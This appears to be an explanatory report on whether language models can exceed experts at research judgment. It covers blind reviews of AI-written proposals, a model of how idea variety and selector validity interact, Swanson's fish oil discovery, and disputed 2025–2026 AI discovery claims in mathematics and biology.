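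Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. Their average scores, out of 100, were:

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2026 | 49 | 75 | 71 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 38 | 61 | 47 |

The proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, but almost entirely on feasibility and expected success. With 48 proposals in each group, even those differences are uncertain. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap of about 8 points in expected success would be roughly one and a half standard errors.

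Comparisons with the human papers are less fair because reviewers read the abstracts of finished papers, which often mention that the method worked. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-generated.

The other models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the six are small or inexpensive, and none is a leading company's flagship, so stronger models might do better. Zhong and colleagues did not train any of them to imitate researchers' choices, so the results show what general-purpose models propose, not how well they could do after imitation training.

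### When variety pays

Whether a laboratory should want more varied ideas depends on how well it can pick the good ones. Suppose the quality of its ideas follows a bell curve, and it pursues the one that its selector scores highest. Out of 100 ideas, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The selector's scores are imperfect, so the chosen idea's real quality is above average by only a fraction of that, equal to the selector's validity:

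expected value of the pick = mean + 2.5 × spread × validity

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the ideas' quality. The table compares a cautious model, whose ideas have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, with an adventurous one, whose ideas have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1:

| Validity of the selector | Pick from the cautious model | Pick from the adventurous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
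| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The adventurous model is the better choice only if the selector's validity exceeds about 0.4. The threshold is 0.65 with 10 ideas to choose from and 0.31 with 1,000. In the earlier estimate from rejected NeurIPS papers, validity was 0.30 for three reviewers and 0.40 for an average without noise. By that estimate, a laboratory that relied on three reviewers would do better with the cautious model, and removing all the noise from their judgments would only make the two models about equally good.

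This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of variety, because a selector's validity is usually higher when the ideas differ more. If the selector's errors are equally large for both models' ideas, the adventurous model does better once the selector's validity among that model's ideas exceeds about 0.27. But unusual ideas may be harder to judge.

Repeated ideas reduce the gain from selecting the best one by less than one might expect. The best of 4,000 different ideas would on average be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 would be about 2.7 above it. So if 95% of Si and colleagues' ideas really were duplicates, and the rest were of typical quality, repetition reduced the potential gain from selection by only a quarter.

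Terwiesch and colleagues' results show how a higher average can outweigh a loss of variety. GPT-4's product ideas were less diverse than the students', but potential customers were more willing to buy them on average, and GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to be among the top 10%. Having an AI rewrite the human ideas made no meaningful difference to their ratings, so GPT-4's advantage did not come simply from better sales pitches. But stated interest in a cheap product is a much easier test than the success of a research project.

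The diversity in these studies also differs somewhat from the spread in the formula, which is variation in quality. Ideas on many subjects can all be mediocre, while ideas on one subject can vary widely in quality. Assigning random topics to a model makes its ideas more different from one another but may not produce any exceptional ones.

### Varied proposals and consistent judging

A laboratory can use different settings for generating proposals and for judging them. It can have a model write proposals at a temperature of 1, with different topics and personas, and then judge them as consistently as possible, for example by averaging many ratings. Random variation is useful during generation because it may produce something new, but during judging it only makes the choice less accurate.

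Si and colleagues' experiment is a partial test of this design. They trimmed the 4,000 ideas on each topic to the distinct ones and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank them in a tournament. In each of five rounds, the model compared pairs of proposals with similar records, and the better one gained a point. One of the researchers also picked the best ideas from the same pool by hand. Expert reviewers then gave these average scores out of 10:

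| | Overall | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.68 | 4.84 |
| AI ideas picked by the model | 4.85 | 5.64 |
| AI ideas picked by a researcher | 5.34 | 5.81 |

The researcher's picks scored about half a point higher overall than the model's, although 17 of the 49 ideas were the same. This suggests the pool contained better ideas than the ones the model picked. The evidence is limited because the difference is only about two standard errors and one person made all the human picks. Si and colleagues also didn't include randomly chosen ideas for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the model's ranking helped.

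In an earlier test on conference papers rewritten as proposals, the ranking model identified the accepted one in 71.4% of pairs. On the new ideas, it agreed with reviewers about which were good only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance, while the reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. A ranking model may therefore do well on ideas that people have already developed and tested but fail on the varied, untested ones it would have to judge in this design.

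The reviewers were also unreliable judges, since the AI ideas lost their lead when Si and colleagues later had researchers carry them out.

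## Combining knowledge from separate fields

Voting and ranking select from existing ideas. A model trained on many fields might also combine facts that no single researcher has put together. That could let it outperform specialists even where they all make the same error, because researchers in another field may have avoided that error or found the fact the specialists are missing.

Suppose medical researchers tend to misread a certain statistical test and statisticians don't. The formula for the effective number of experts shows how much it helps to consult both groups. If two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a field and 0.1 across fields, ten experts from one field are worth 1.6 independent ones, and five from each of two fields are worth 2.6. But nine from one field and one from the other are worth only 1.8. A language model's training text on a medical question is probably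 lopsided in this way, since most people who write about medicine work in it.

A model trained to imitate experts predicts the answer that usually follows a question. If someone asks it to review a medical proposal, it may misinterpret a statistical test because medical reviewers often do, even though it would explain the test correctly to a statistician.

When no specialist knows all the facts needed to answer a question, taking a vote among them can't help, because none of them will give the right answer. The model has to combine the facts itself, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization.

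### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best-known link of this kind is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold narrows the blood vessels of the fingers and toes. He worked from published papers, starting with their titles. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* and *EpiphaNet* between them give the steps:

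1. Papers on Raynaud's disease reported that patients tend to have thicker blood, platelets that clump together more, and red blood cells that bend less easily.
2. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's disease, reported that fish oil thins the blood, reduces clumping and makes red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore relieve Raynaud's disease.

Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he looked for pairs of complementary literatures with no articles in common, and he found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. Specialists in each field could have been right about everything they had studied and still missed the connection.

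*EpiphaNet* describes the fish oil link as "therapeutically useful", but the chain of reasoning could not have established that. Thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, in which case thinning it would do little for the symptoms. Effects also shrink along a chain. If the correlation between fish oil and blood thickness were 0.3, and that between blood thickness and symptoms were also 0.3, the correlation between fish oil and symptoms by that route would be only 0.09. A clinical trial is needed to find out whether such an effect exists and is large enough to matter.

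The search was also harder than the story suggests. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from each disease and ranked everything indirectly connected to it. When the program counted shared connections, fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's disease and magnesium ranked 166th for migraine. A more elaborate score ranked them 1,512th and 458th, so a laboratory that tested the top hundred suggestions for each disease would have missed both with either method.

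Some of the suggestions ranked above fish oil may also have been good, so the low ranks don't prove that the program failed. The paper also points out that Swanson did not use "open" discovery, which starts from a disease and looks for any possible treatment. In "closed" discovery, which is much easier, the researcher already has a disease and a treatment in mind and looks for facts that connect them. *EpiphaNet* describes the discovery as if Swanson had started from Raynaud's disease alone. If he already suspected that fish oil might help, that suspicion was part of the discovery, and his method doesn't explain where it came from.

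### Looking where no one else is looking

Some links stay undiscovered because no group of researchers is in a position to notice them. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built "human-aware" models that take account of scientists as well as the content of their papers. These models forecast future discoveries with roughly twice the precision (the share of predicted discoveries that were later made) of an earlier model that had learned only from the wording of millions of materials science abstracts.

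This is good evidence that scientists' positions affect what they discover. It is weaker evidence about the merit of those discoveries, because such a forecast counts as correct whenever researchers make the predicted discovery, even if they overlooked a better one.

Sourati and Evans also tuned their models to avoid links that researchers are likely to find themselves. Suppose two possible links look equally plausible from the literature, but fifty researchers know both ends of the first and nobody knows both ends of the second. A model that forecasts discoveries should pick the first link, while a model tuned this way should pick the second. They call hypotheses like the second "alien" because people are unlikely to imagine or pursue them until the distant future. In an earlier version of the work, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), they question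 whether AI that mimics people is the best investment, given that the world already has tens of millions of scientists and engineers.

The proposal uses a model of experts to find what the experts will miss, which an ordinary imitator cannot do. But the model picks alien hypotheses because nobody is likely to publish on them soon, so the publication record can't show whether they are any good. Someone has to test them by simulation or experiment. Wang and colleagues' citation study offers only limited, indirect support, since novel papers were more likely than others to be highly cited but also more likely to be among the least cited.

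### Why models had made so few connections

Language models are trained on far more text than Swanson read. In early 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes him as saying that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. Swanson reasoned about fish oil in this way.

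Models may not have revealed connections between separate fields because nobody had asked them to. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, joked in 2023 that they had probably made such connections already, but by 2025 he was less sure. The essay *ai daydreaming*, on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that expensive models could "daydream" and developers could train cheaper ones on the results.

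Asking about every pair of topics would take a lot of computing, because 10,000 topics form about 50 million pairs. Recognising the good pairs is harder still. Suppose one pair in 100,000 holds a valuable link, or 500 in total, and a judge recognises all of them but also approves 1% of the worthless pairs. The judge would approve about 500,000 pairs, of which only one in a thousand would be valuable. Models that rate nearly every idea as fairly good are badly suited to this task, as are review panels whose scores are poor measures of an idea's value. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a formal proof with almost no false approvals.

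The models may also have trouble combining facts they have learned. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model did much better on questions that combined two experts' facts if it could write out the intermediate step. A developer can fairly easily have a model write out that step once somebody has posed the question, but not for a question that nobody has thought of.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, is more pessimistic. According to Slashdot, he thinks that AI is only filling in the blanks between known facts, and that it must question its own training data to make scientific breakthroughs. Swanson's fish oil link also filled in a blank between known facts, so if Wolf is right, models could still make discoveries like it, though not ones that overturn what a whole field believes.

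AI companies have since announced many discoveries. A discovery would show that imitation can exceed experts by combining fields only if it joined separate fields, the model made the link itself, and the model's training did not include outcomes. None of the recent cases below clearly meets all three conditions.

### Erdős problems and 722 manuscripts

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, objected at once. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Human mathematicians had therefore supplied every answer. Finding these papers was still useful,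 since papers may describe the same problem in different terms. Swanson's method also began with finding papers that the specialists had not read.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI made much larger claims, this time about new proofs. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about one problem in eleven. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too.

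Mathematicians have checked only part of this material. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that affected two others, and reports that the company revised 14 more. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total. The real error rate is probably much higher, because few people had read the papers by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions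 to have errors that may be serious.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release confirmed the results, but later says mathematicians still need to assess them. IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed the results.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper explains the same proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code and the paper do not contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but the paper could still mislead readers who want to know how it was solved.

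It isn't clear how many of the 722 manuscripts combine separate fields. They cover subjects from number theory to statistical physics, but a model can work in many fields without combining them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, or about 3%. Mathematicians could search the proofs themselves for methods from other fields, though even specialists find some of the papers hard to follow.

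It is also unclear how much people contributed. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not published the prompts, and Sutherland regards the claim as unverified until others can use the model. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If it did, that would be more relevant to research judgment than the proofs are, because someone has to see that a question is worth asking before anyone can answer it. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

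The model's training is the main reason not to credit imitation. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning on its latest models, and a proof checker can supply the reward. A later result makes imitation look especially unlikely to be the whole explanation. On October 26 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that gave their most common answer would have answered that it was true. If the disproof holds up, the model avoided an error that experts shared and reached a conclusion it did not learn from them, though it may well have used methods of proof that it learned from mathematicians.

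### An enzyme system in viruses

Credit for the Navier–Stokes solution is also in dispute. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Anthropic faces similar questions about a discovery in biology.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had about 950 Claude agents search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern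 resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The claim of novelty is fairly narrow. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that scientists already knew of the enzyme, and that the repeats and a partner gene beside them were new. Nobody has established what the system does.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for much of their work and shown it drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript on the subject. *New York Times* journalists reviewed messages and other records of this work for a report carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery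 on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said he finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and gave the agents five examples, and they have not published their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that most of the people behind the work are senior specialists.

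Claude may also have learned some of the information from public documents. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including his. Patent applications usually become public after about 18 months, so Claude's ordinary training text could have included this one. The application would not explain much if it described the enzymes but not the repeats.

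Claude may have found the enzyme system independently. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the odd repeats. This supports Anthropic's account, but a model with some earlier hint of the pattern might have produced a similar transcript. Two careful searches of the same databases for oddities could easily find the same one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

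Whoever deserves the credit, the discovery did not depend much on combining distant fields, because the enzyme, the virus and the comparison with CRISPR all belong to molecular biology. Claude's advantage was that it could examine far more sequences than a biologist has time for. A low temperature, a vote among experts and skill generalization in Abreu and colleagues' sense contributed little to that advantage.

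The step closest to research judgment was choosing 20 systems out of 3,500. By imitating biologists' writing, Claude may have learned what they find interesting, but Anthropic also trains it in biology, and the agents could run analyses and check their hypotheses against data. Anthropic hasn't compared the agents' choices with those of biologists given the same 3,500 candidates. Making that comparison and testing both selections in the laboratory could show whether Claude chooses better. Repeating the search with another company's model that Mestre's group had never used would help show whether the discovery depended on what the group had told Claude.
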